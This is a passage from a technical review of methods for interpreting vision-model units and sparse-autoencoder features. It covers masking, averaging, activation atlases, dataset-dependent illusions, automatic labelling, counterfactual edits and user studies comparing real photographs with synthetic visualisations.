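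The score is a quick check to run before cropping. If a feature's activity jumps to another patch when the photograph shifts slightly, there is little reason to crop the patch where it was first active. A low score is less conclusive, because a feature could be reliably active next to its evidence rather than on it.

### Masks that add evidence

Masking can also add a feature to an image. The edge detector described earlier subtracts the brightness of its left strip from that of its right strip. A bare wall with a brightness of 0.6 gives it an activation of 0. If a researcher covers the left strip with a black mask, the unit detects the boundary of the mask as an edge, and its activation rises to 0.6, twice the highest value in the street photographs.

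A grey or blurred mask would reduce the effect, but any fill has a colour and texture that some unit may respond to. The masked image should therefore go back through the network. If its activation is much lower than the original's, the mask has probably removed something the unit responds to. If it is much higher, the mask may have added something the unit responds to, or removed something that was suppressing it. When a mask only guides the reader's eye, as darkened surroundings often do, it is better to show the original photograph beside it, with the original activation.

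### Grids, overlays and averages

A grid shows each example separately, so a reader can see how much the examples vary, notice one that doesn't fit, and check each against its activation. But the reader has to work out what the examples have in common.

Overlaying stacks semi-transparent images, and averaging takes the mean of each pixel, x̄ = (1/n)·Σ x_i. Both methods automatically fade backgrounds that differ between examples towards a uniform grey, while anything that appears in the same place in every example remains visible, whether or not it activates the unit. But the result is not a real example, and the unit's activation on it need not be close to its average activation on the originals.

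Averaging real examples can erase the feature that a channel responds to. Suppose a researcher takes a hundred pictures of bicycle wheels that strongly activate a channel, crops them to the same size, centres them and averages them. The radiating spokes point in different directions, so they blur into an even grey disc. This average may not activate the channel at all, yet a reader would conclude that the channel responds to discs. Rotating the wheels to line up their spokes would prevent this, but only a researcher who already suspected that the spokes mattered would think to do it.

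Averaging can also merge different shapes that a neuron responds to. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* tested CLIP on 500 synthetic images of simple shapes and found a neuron, number 563 in block 16, that responds to both circles and squares. If a researcher averaged equal numbers of black squares and black circles on white, all of the same width and with the same centre, the result would be a black disc with four grey corners. That shape was not in the dataset, and the neuron may or may not respond to it. A grid of the original images would show the circles and squares separately.

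For each neuron, the study took the 30 images with the highest activation and counted how often each shape, colour and position occurred, instead of making a composite. Counting keeps circles and squares separate, but it works only for properties labelled in advance. For unlabelled photographs, a researcher can group the top images by visual similarity and average within each group. This reduces the risk of merging different things the neuron responds to, provided the groups are distinct.

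### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) combined real examples with optimisation in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activation vector at a random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the vectors on a plane so that similar ones were close together, then laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. Finally, they used optimisation to generate an image for each average.

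If v is the average vector and h is the activation vector that the generated image produces, the search maximises

(h·v)^{n+1} / (‖h‖·‖v‖)^n

The score is the dot product h·v multiplied by the n-th power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine factor is needed because a long vector can have a large dot product with v even when it points in a somewhat different direction. For example, if v = (1, 0), the dot product is 10 for h = (10, 10) and 8 for h = (8, 0). With n = 2, the scores are 5 and 8, so the vector that points in the same direction as v scores higher.

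The activations in an atlas come from photographs, so each cell represents a pattern of neuron activity close to patterns that real images have produced. The pictures in the cells are synthetic and, like any other optimised image, can contain invented detail. Andrej Karpathy's earlier CNN codes map also arranges images by their activations but displays the photographs themselves. Carter and colleagues prefer generated images because they show more explicitly which features the network is responding to.

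An atlas avoids the grey disc because it averages activations instead of pixels, and wheels at different angles can produce similar vectors in a later layer. Averaging can still merge alternatives. If one photograph gives (1, 0) for "wheel but no orange" and another gives (0, 1) for "orange but no wheel", their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the same direction as the vector for a photograph containing both. The optimiser may then draw a wheel made of orange segments. UMAP usually keeps such different vectors apart, but flattening hundreds of dimensions into two distorts some distances. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in the averages, and that the layout is sensitive to the algorithm's settings. They also tried averaging within clusters, but judged the resulting images harder to interpret.

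They tested some patterns from the atlas on photographs. When they compared the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a picture that resembled both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such additions, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and changed the classification to the intended one in about two out of five cases. Choosing the best corner and size for each addition raised this to about half. They stress that many comparisons between classes don't reveal anything like this. The successes show that a synthetic picture based on averaged activations can suggest a hypothesis that holds for real images, and they support that hypothesis more strongly than the picture's appearance does.

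### What remains guaranteed

Every unaltered example in a composite is a real input for which the network produced the recorded activation. "Unaltered" means as the network received it, which is often a resized and cropped copy of the original photograph. Anyone with the same model and the same copy can repeat the measurement, so a composite should come with a list of the source images, the positions and their activations.

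The recorded activation is guaranteed to hold for the whole input. For a convolutional unit, it also holds for a crop of the full receptive field, because pixels outside that field cannot affect the activation at that position. The crop must keep its original size and place, since enlarging it to fill the frame creates a new input. For a transformer unit after the first attention layer, any patch may have contributed, so the guarantee applies only to the complete image. Masked images, overlays and averages have no recorded activation until someone runs them through the network.

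## When real examples mislead, and what controlled changes reveal

When a photograph strongly activates a unit, we know that something in it caused the response, but not what. Collections of such photographs can mislead in three ways. Most of them may contain a confound alongside the feature the unit responds to. The dataset may lack the images that would be most informative. And the images with the highest activations may be unlike most of what the unit responds to.

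### Confounds and gaps

Suppose nine in ten of the images that activate a unit contain a confound, as with the dog and the tennis ball, but here it has no effect on the activation. If a researcher picks nine of these images at random, all nine will contain the confound 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). With 24 images, this happens only 8 per cent of the time, and one strong example without the confound is enough to show that the unit doesn't need it. More examples therefore help, but if the confound accompanies the feature in every image, no selection of real images can separate the two.

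Nguyen and colleagues point out that a dataset may also lack many informative images, because the space of possible images is so vast. Suppose a unit responds to something found in one photograph in 100,000. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them shows it. If none does, the researcher will still get a grid of the nine top-ranked photographs, but they will show things that activate the unit only weakly.

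A gap in ImageNet could also explain why lamps ranked highest there for the "Brazil" feature that Stevens and colleagues examined in DINOv2. They concluded that the feature doesn't reliably detect Brazilian symbols, which is convincing if the lamps activate it about as strongly as Brazilian scenes do. If the lamps activate it much less, ImageNet may contain too few scenes of Brazil.

### One neuron, three datasets, three meanings

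In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. They examined the 768 neurons in the final layer of BERT, a text model, reading them at a special position often used to summarise the whole sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

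For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top passages from the question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who saw only one would have little reason to doubt that its pattern was what the neuron responded to.

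To find out how common this was, the researchers examined the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen by activation or at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

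The result for random directions is more troubling, because their top sentences seemed as meaningful as those of neurons even though nothing in training singles these directions out. A clear pattern among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region, so a simple classifier can tell the datasets apart. On a map where distance east represents a neuron's activation, the easternmost Quora questions are close together, so they resemble one another, and they happen to be about songs. The easternmost Wikipedia passages are close together in another part of the map and happen to begin with dates. Songs and dates need not become more common towards the east in general.

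Some meanings held across datasets. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common words and word fragments became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and of 1.9 per cent in all four datasets.

Combining the datasets and taking a single top ten would often hide the problem. When the researchers compared the top-ten activations from pairs of datasets, the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. Otherwise, every top sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset. Showing the top examples from each dataset separately avoids this.

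*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of language models, drew its examples from The Pile, a large text collection made up of many smaller ones, and each set of top examples came from at least two of these. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one language model and left images to future work, so their percentages may not apply to vision models.

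### Scoring a label

Misleading examples can also cause errors when a model labels features automatically. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (2026), Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how the choice of images affects these labels. They used computer-generated faces, slides of tissue from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. They trained SAEs on embeddings from DINOv3 for the faces and satellite images, and from UNI2, a model made for tissue slides, for the cancer images. They then gave a labelling model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4.1, images that activated a feature and images that didn't, and it wrote a short label for the difference.

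To score a label, GPT-4.1 judged whether it applied to each of up to 100 new images that activated the feature and up to 100 that did not. Precision is the share of images judged to match that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating images judged to match. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Random guessing gives about 50 per cent. A judge that is right about 80 of the 100 images in each group gets 80 per cent for precision, recall and F1.

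Meissen and colleagues tested the procedure on 14 facial attributes they already knew. The correct labels scored 88.2 per cent on average, and the automatic labels scored 85.2 per cent when the contrasting images were random real ones. Some automatic labels were still wrong. "Red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick", and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

A high score doesn't rule out a confound. Suppose a feature tracks its true concept with an F1 score of φ, and a share c of the images with that concept also fit a wrong label. If the same share of the images that fit the wrong label also have the true concept, and the feature's errors are independent of the overlap, the wrong label scores about c·φ. For example, if a feature tracks glasses with a score of 0.95, 80 per cent of people with glasses have grey hair, and 80 per cent of people with grey hair wear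 glasses, the label "grey hair" scores about 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A correct label for a less reliable feature, with φ = 0.76, would get the same score.

Showing more images improved the labels in all three collections, as the calculation with nine and 24 examples would suggest. When Meissen and colleagues increased the number of examples from one to 24, the average score rose from 48.2 to 60.9 per cent for faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 per cent for tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 per cent for satellite images.

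### When the strongest examples are not typical

Meissen and colleagues also varied how strongly the example images had to activate the feature. In the table, "top 90 per cent" means they chose at random from all but the weakest tenth of the images that activate the feature, and "most extreme" means they took the images with the highest activations. The numbers are average F1 scores in per cent, for labels written by GPT-4.1.

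| Images shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90 per cent | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Top 50 per cent | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Top 10 per cent | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

For faces, labels improved as the examples got stronger, up to about the top fifth. For tissue and satellite images, a moderate range worked best, and labels from the most extreme images were about six points worse.

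Meissen and colleagues suggest that the strongest examples in real data are often outliers. They describe a feature for hypochromasia, or unusually pale staining of tissue, that may respond most strongly to empty slides because they have very little stain. Someone who saw only the top images would probably call it a feature for blank slides and miss its response to pale tissue. The software that rendered the faces doesn't produce such outliers, which may be why extreme examples were less misleading there. Top images may also mislead because they are too alike to show what images across the whole range have in common.

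The BERT study also found that the 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations. One question about a rap lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. A sentence whose vector is far from all the others is likely to have extreme values for many neurons at once, so it gives little information about any one of them. But the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10 per cent of sentences, so dataset dependence is a separate problem that removing outliers does not solve.

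### Generated counterfactuals against real negatives

Negative examples, which do not activate the unit, help expose confounds. If all the positive examples show smiling people with glasses, some negatives with smiles make "smiling" a less likely label. The ideal negative would be a counterfactual, a copy of a positive image with only the feature changed.

Meissen and colleagues generated such pairs by changing an image's embedding and decoding the result. If z is the embedding, v is the feature's direction and a is the current value along that direction, the embedding with a new value a* is

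z* = z + (a* − a)·v/‖v‖²

Suppose v = (3, 4) and z = (3, −1), so a = 9 − 4 = 5. To lower the value to 0, the formula subtracts 5·(3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which gives z* = (2.4, −1.8). The new value is 7.2 − 7.2 = 0, and the component at right angles to v is unchanged. The researchers made one version with a high value and one with a low value, and a diffusion model turned each into an image.

The generated image only approximately reflects the exact change made to the embedding. When faces generated from unsteered embeddings were passed back through DINOv3, the new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction. Two generated images can therefore differ in ways not specified by the formula.

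The researchers compared these pairs with other kinds of negatives. "Nearest real image" means the real image whose embedding was closest to the steered one.

| Negatives | Faces, GPT-4.1 (F1, %) | Faces, Qwen3 (F1, %) | Tissue, GPT-4.1 (F1, %) | Satellite, GPT-4.1 (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random real images | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real image | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
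| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, generated counterfactuals scored higher than random negatives on faces (67.2 against 65.9 per cent), but lower on tissue (60.5 against 68.4) and satellite images (65.2 against 69.6). On tissue and satellite images, they also did worse than using no negatives at all.

Even the advantage on faces depended on the labelling model. When Qwen3-VL, a smaller model with public weights, wrote the labels, random negatives scored higher, 66.9 to 64.7. Both differences exceed the 0.6 points that the researchers estimate is enough on faces to rule out chance in the choice of scoring images. GPT-4.1 scored the labels in both cases, so the reversal must come from how the two labelling models used the images.

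Meissen and colleagues attribute the poor results on the other collections to the kind of concept involved. Glasses are a local addition to a face, so the obvious counterfactual is the same face without them, and the eyes, hair and background can stay the same. But if a satellite image shows only open water, the generator has to replace the water with something else, such as forest, fields or a town. Each replacement adds its own colours and textures, so the labelling model can't distinguish a response to the presence of water from a response to the absence of trees. Many tissue features, such as "dense cellular architecture", have the same problem.

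The nearest real images did worse than random ones in every test, even though they should have been the next best choice. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that real images that differ only in the target concept are rare.

Some features are also hard to label whichever negatives the labelling model is given. Of the 512 features for faces, 281 scored below 75 per cent with both random and generated negatives. Each method reached 75 per cent on more than 50 features where the other did not. Choosing the better label for each feature would have raised the average to 72.1 per cent, so it is worth trying both methods and keeping the label that scores higher on new images.

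### Changing one attribute at a time

Counterfactual pairs can also test a proposed label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of pairs for this, both made with Flux2, an image generator that can edit existing pictures. In one, Flux2 changed a single attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted, while keeping the bird's identity, pose and background. In the other, it removed one kind of object from a busy scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand, because a faulty edit would make the test meaningless.

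They first matched features to attributes using unedited photographs, choosing up to three SAE features whose activity best predicted where people had marked the attribute. They then measured how the matched features responded to the edits:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Each Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched feature is active. One Δ covers attributes that the edit adds, and the other covers attributes that it removes. If the features switch on in 60 per cent of pairs when an edit adds their attribute, and switch off in 50 per cent when an edit removes that attribute, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

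A better match in real photographs did not guarantee a better response to edits. For one common design, the TopK SAE, larger dictionaries (up to 2,048 features) matched the bird attributes better, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In the busy scenes, three of the four SAE designs had a similar problem at large sizes. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, and some will fit the labels because of a confound or by chance. Exemplars have the same weakness, because they too show only which things occur together.

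An edit can also have little effect on a classifier's decision even when the classifier uses the edited attribute. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a poisoned classifier that relied on both hair colour and sex. Changing one left the other as evidence for the original class, and the decision changed about half the time.

Suppose each cue adds 1 to the class score if it supports the class and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A face with both cues scores 2. Changing the hair lowers the score to 0, which is on the decision boundary, so small details determine the decision. Someone who looked only at the decision might conclude that hair doesn't matter, although changing it altered the score as much as changing the sex would have. It is therefore better to record the score or activation itself, and to test the two changes separately and together.

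### Exaggerating a feature in a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* offers a way to edit a photograph without a separate generator. It starts from the photograph x₀ and changes it to maximise

a(x) − λ·‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

where f gives the activations of an early layer and λ sets how closely the result must resemble the original. At each step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to both images. The result shows what the network would need more of in this particular photograph, whereas a search from noise shows something that may bear no relation to it.

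The penalty uses an early layer because distances between pixels can be misleading. For example, two plain grey images with brightness values of 0.4 and 0.6 have a root-mean-square difference of 0.2, but an image with fine stripes of both values differs from each by only 0.14. A penalty on pixel distances is therefore small for faint stripes, and in practice it allowed faint patterns to spread across the background. The same stripes cause a large change in an early layer, because its edge detectors respond to stripes but not to plain grey.

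An accentuated image can suggest that the original photograph contains something it doesn't. *Feature Accentuation* altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the network's score for "school bus". The image changed considerably, although "school bus" was among the classes the original photograph suppressed most, so a viewer might think the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, the method hides changes in regions that were unimportant to the feature in the original photograph. It sets the threshold for importance using many photographs, because even the most important region of a single photograph may matter very little.

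The researchers tested the method on photographs that strongly activated a unit for reasons its top dataset example might not explain. For each of 50 units in InceptionV1, about 100 people per group saw such a photograph and chose which of two similar images would also activate the unit. Those who also saw an accentuated version of the photograph were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent for those who saw the unit's top dataset example and 50.3 per cent for those who saw neither. The paper reports the advantage over dataset examples as statistically significant (p = 0.021), but it is only 2.5 points, and each average has a standard error of about 5 points. The test also used only one dataset example per unit, so it doesn't show how accentuation compares with a varied grid of examples.

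### Suppressing "blue feathers"

Stevens and colleagues changed a feature inside the network without changing the photograph. They selected the wing in a picture of a blue jay that a CLIP-based classifier had identified correctly. The exemplars for the most active SAE feature there suggested that it represented "blue feathers". When the researchers lowered this feature's activation, the prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

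The exemplars alone could not have shown that the classifier uses the feature to recognise a blue jay. The new answer is also more informative than a drop in confidence would have been. If the feature had represented wings in general, we would have less reason to expect the classifier to answer with a similar bird that isn't blue.

But the test shows how the later layers use the feature, not what activates it. The feature might respond to blue feathers, to any blue surface, or to a background common in photographs of blue jays, and the classifier could treat any of these as evidence for the species. Recolouring the wing in the photograph and measuring the feature again would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppressing other features by the same amount would also help, by showing whether the prediction changes just as easily.

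Stevens and colleagues ran a partial check of this kind in another experiment. They lowered a "sand" feature at every position in a beach scene, while a classifier labeled each part of the image. The labels for the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed, so the edit was not damaging the activations indiscriminately. Both experiments are illustrations and don't measure how often such tests succeed.

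### Two strawberry features

The blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* shows how to use edited inputs to find out what a feature responds to. Its author trained an SAE with 12,288 features on DINOv3's summary of each image and generated a picture for each feature. Two pictures showed strawberries. Feature 1511 seemed to represent a single strawberry and feature 2314 a group of them.

To exaggerate the difference, the author removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. For directions u and w of length 1, this leaves u − (u·w)w. The new picture for feature 1511 showed one whole strawberry with its seeds and top, and the one for feature 2314 showed many, some cut open. The strawberries differed in number, in size and in whether they were whole, and any of these could explain the difference between the features.

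The author tested the size and number of strawberries separately. Shrinking a single strawberry lowered the activation of feature 1511 and raised that of feature 2314, though feature 2314 also began to fall once the strawberry was about 30 pixels wide. Adding strawberries, each 125 pixels wide, also lowered the activation of feature 1511 and raised that of feature 2314. Size and number both seem to matter. The total amount of red can't explain both results, since shrinking a strawberry reduces it and adding strawberries increases it.

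Slicing had a different effect.

| Image | Feature 1511 | Feature 2314 |
|---|---|---|
| One large whole strawberry | 0.511 | 0.218 |
| One large sliced strawberry | 0.067 | 0.160 |

Feature 1511 lost 87 per cent of its activation, and feature 2314 lost 27 per cent. The author concludes that feature 1511 responds specifically to single, large, whole strawberries, and feature 2314 to many small ones, whether whole or sliced.

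The case for feature 1511 is fairly good, because each of the three changes lowered its activation. The case for feature 2314 is weaker, because the claim that it responds to sliced strawberries rests on one large sliced strawberry, which activated it less than the whole one did. No test used several small slices, which is what the label describes. The slicing test covers only two of the eight possible combinations of size, number and slicing, with two options for each.

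The changes may not have been entirely separate either. If the image was 224 pixels square, as wide as the largest strawberry in the size test, four strawberries of 125 pixels could not fit without overlapping. Some would have been partly hidden, so the number test may also have changed how many whole strawberries were visible. The sliced strawberry was a close-up and may also have differed from the whole one in colour and background. Repeating the test with several photographs of each kind would reduce that risk, and adding cherries and tomatoes would show whether the features respond only to strawberries.

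## Which pictures help people predict a unit's activity

Someone who knows what a unit responds to should be able to predict its activation on new images. Researchers therefore test people's understanding of a unit by showing them pictures of what it responds to, then asking which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Unlike the earlier ratings of whether SAE features looked interpretable, this test has right and wrong answers, so imagining a pattern that isn't there should not help.

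### Photographs against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the test on channels of InceptionV1. They generated synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term, and took real examples from ImageNet's validation set. They intended the real examples as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat.

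Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels. The researchers had picked nine because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret, and the other 36 at random. One side of the screen showed nine reference pictures that activated the channel as strongly as possible, and the other showed nine that activated it as little as possible. The two test images in the middle were always real photographs from the extremes of the channel's range. People chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with real examples and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without reference pictures, they were close to chance.

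Participants were also more confident with real examples and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Some described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand.

A larger experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them new to the field, on 80 channels and varied how many pictures they saw. In 2021 the team repeated the original comparison online with 260 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

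| Experiment | Pictures shown | Real examples | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Nine strong, nine weak | 92 | 82 |
| 23 people | Nine strong, nine weak | 91 | 72 |
| 23 people | One strong | 73 | 65 |
| 260 people, online | Nine strong, nine weak | 84 | 65 |

Real examples also worked better in the two remaining arrangements, which were nine strong pictures alone and one strong picture with one weak one. Experts did no better than beginners, and choosing channels by hand made at most a small difference.

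The synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, which might have made them a poor guide to how the channels respond to photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activation matched that of the real examples. The resulting images had little contrast, hardly resembled anything meaningful and looked no more like photographs than the earlier synthetic images did.

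Results also varied between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, four of the ten people answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with real examples. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to say much about either channel, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that real examples are better for every unit.

### Covering part of a photograph

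In the test above, a person can often answer correctly by recognising the surroundings, so it does not test the claim that optimisation separates causes from confounds. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested whether people could predict how changing a photograph would affect a unit's activity.

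The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of it with a plain square, trying every possible position. They kept the copies with the highest and lowest remaining activation. Participants saw reference pictures showing what the channel responds to, then chose the copy they thought activated it more. Both copies show the same scene, so a general resemblance to the reference pictures is little help, and participants have to know which part of the scene matters. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, real examples will usually show whole faces, while a synthetic image might show only eyes. If the claim is right, people who see the synthetic image should do better.

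The experiment used 18 InceptionV1 channels and five groups of 50 people recruited online.

| Pictures shown | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 |
| Nine real examples, five real and four synthetic, or nine real examples blurred outside the most activating square | 66 to 67 |
| None | 60 |

Every group that saw pictures did significantly better than the group that saw none, but the type of picture made no significant difference. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. A rule that ignores the channel, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, scored 63 per cent. The pictures therefore added about four points to what a person could score knowing nothing about the channel.

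This is good evidence that these synthetic images did not give people the promised advantage in finding what causes a unit's activity. It doesn't show that the images contained the wrong features, since people may have misread them. The covering was also crude, as each square was 90 pixels wide and hid about 16 per cent of the image, enough to cover a dog's eyes and muzzle together. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that matters.

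The placement of the squares may also have mattered. Their positions were chosen by activation alone, so one copy didn't necessarily hide the cause while the other hid a confound. For example, the photographs that activate the tennis ball unit usually also contain a dog. If one copy hides the ball and the other hides a patch of lawn, a person who wrongly believes that the unit needs both the ball and the dog will still answer correctly.

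### Nine networks and harder photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the original two-photograph test to 767 units in nine networks, including InceptionV1, several ResNets, two vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

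With real examples, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and larger or newer networks were no easier to predict than InceptionV1. Real examples helped people more than synthetic images did in every network tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial alterations produced noticeably more helpful synthetic images than the ordinary version, but real examples were still far better.

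The researchers then made the test harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method. The reference pictures stayed the same, but the strongly activating test photograph now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. With real examples, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test synthetic images at those levels.

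The usual grid of top photographs seems to help people predict mainly which other photographs will activate the unit most strongly. This may be because units respond to different things at different strengths. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this explanation because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Their argument isn't conclusive, since a polysemantic unit that responds to both cats and cars could still produce a smooth curve if the two ranges of activation overlapped.

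These three studies leave out most of what researchers use today. They tested channels and other built-in parts of the networks, not SAE features. Their synthetic images came from the 2017 method, so the results do not cover MACO, *VITAL*, generators with a learned prior or feature icons. The 2020 and 2021 studies used only InceptionV1. The 2023 study tested vision transformers only with real examples, because the researchers saw no generally accepted way to generate images for these models. None of the studies included DINOv2, DINOv3 or a model that generates images.

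Later user studies have not filled the gap. The MACO and *VITAL* studies had no group that saw real examples, and *Feature Accentuation* showed people only one real example per unit. In the MACO study, people found a vision transformer, a newer type of network, significantly harder to predict than ResNet50 or VGG16, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

### What people make of SAE features

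Two studies from 2026 test how well people understand SAE features, although neither compares real examples with synthetic images.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) reports a small study of two features from an SAE trained on DINOv2's patch vectors for photographs of birds. Participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature, each divided into a grid of 16 squares marked 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation. Participants described in their own words what the feature responded to, then predicted the 16 scores for each of ten new photographs, five with high activation and five chosen at random.

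Most participants recognised that one feature had to do with branches and the other with water, but their descriptions differed enough to produce different predictions. For the first feature, one person wrote only "tree branches", another included the blue background, and a third could not decide between the bird's habitat and its size. For the second, one person thought that stronger waves produced stronger activation, another pointed to the colour of the water, and another to the animal's surroundings in general. Given a photograph of a calm blue pond, the person who mentioned waves would predict low activation and the person who mentioned colour would predict high activation. Given a bird in grass, only the person who mentioned the surroundings would predict much activation.

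The divergence was probably greater among all 21 participants, because the researchers excluded five whose descriptions of both features were missing or too vague, such as "I don't know".

Chiaburu and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and true scores, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. It averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. For water, the standard deviation between participants was 0.31, so some people predicted the feature well and others poorly after seeing the same photographs. Six of the new photographs did not activate the feature being tested at all. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these, and those seven tended to have written more detailed descriptions. The study used only two features, both among the most active, so it can't show how well people understand SAE features in general.

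Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested far more features, from six vision transformers including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people.

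The click score depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with values no higher than the one clicked, and let q be the corresponding share for the map's average value. For a click above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − q)/(1 − q)

Below the average, the score is 0.5·p/q. If 80 per cent of a map lies below its average, a click on a pixel hotter than 95 per cent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5·(0.15/0.20), or about 0.88. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click on this map would score 0.35 on average, so the score needed to beat random clicking depends on how concentrated the activity is.

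The median click score, multiplied by 100, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary classifier of the same size. Colin and colleagues also used a language model to turn each description into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The median similarity ranged from 0.43 for DINOv2 to 0.52 for the same classifier. Unrelated descriptions can also score above zero, so these numbers are better for comparing networks than for judging how fully people agreed.

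Participants were nevertheless most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.7 on a five-point scale. People can feel sure about a feature they locate poorly and describe inconsistently. Because everyone saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heat maps together, the study cannot show which of these helped or misled them.

### Matching without understanding

Real examples clearly beat synthetic images in the two-photograph test, but participants could have succeeded by choosing the test photograph that looked more like the examples. The examples and the test photographs come from the same dataset and from the same end of the unit's range. In the 2020 experiments, both the strong examples and the strong test photographs were among the 110, out of 50,000, that activated the channel most. Synthetic images are less useful for this kind of matching because they don't look like photographs.

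The tennis-ball unit shows how well someone can predict a unit's activity while being wrong about what it responds to. Only photographs with a ball activate it. In the invented dataset, a dog appears in nine in ten of the photographs with a ball and in two in nine of those without one. Suppose a participant sees nine examples that all contain a dog and concludes that the unit responds to dogs. The researcher then draws one test photograph at random from those that activate the unit and one from those that don't.

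| Dog in the activating photograph | Dog in the other photograph | How often (%) | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 70.0 | Right |
| Yes | Yes | 20.0 | A guess |
| No | No | 7.8 | A guess |
| No | Yes | 2.2 | Wrong |

If half the guesses are right, the participant scores 84 per cent despite having a completely wrong belief about the unit. People shown real examples in the online experiment scored about the same.

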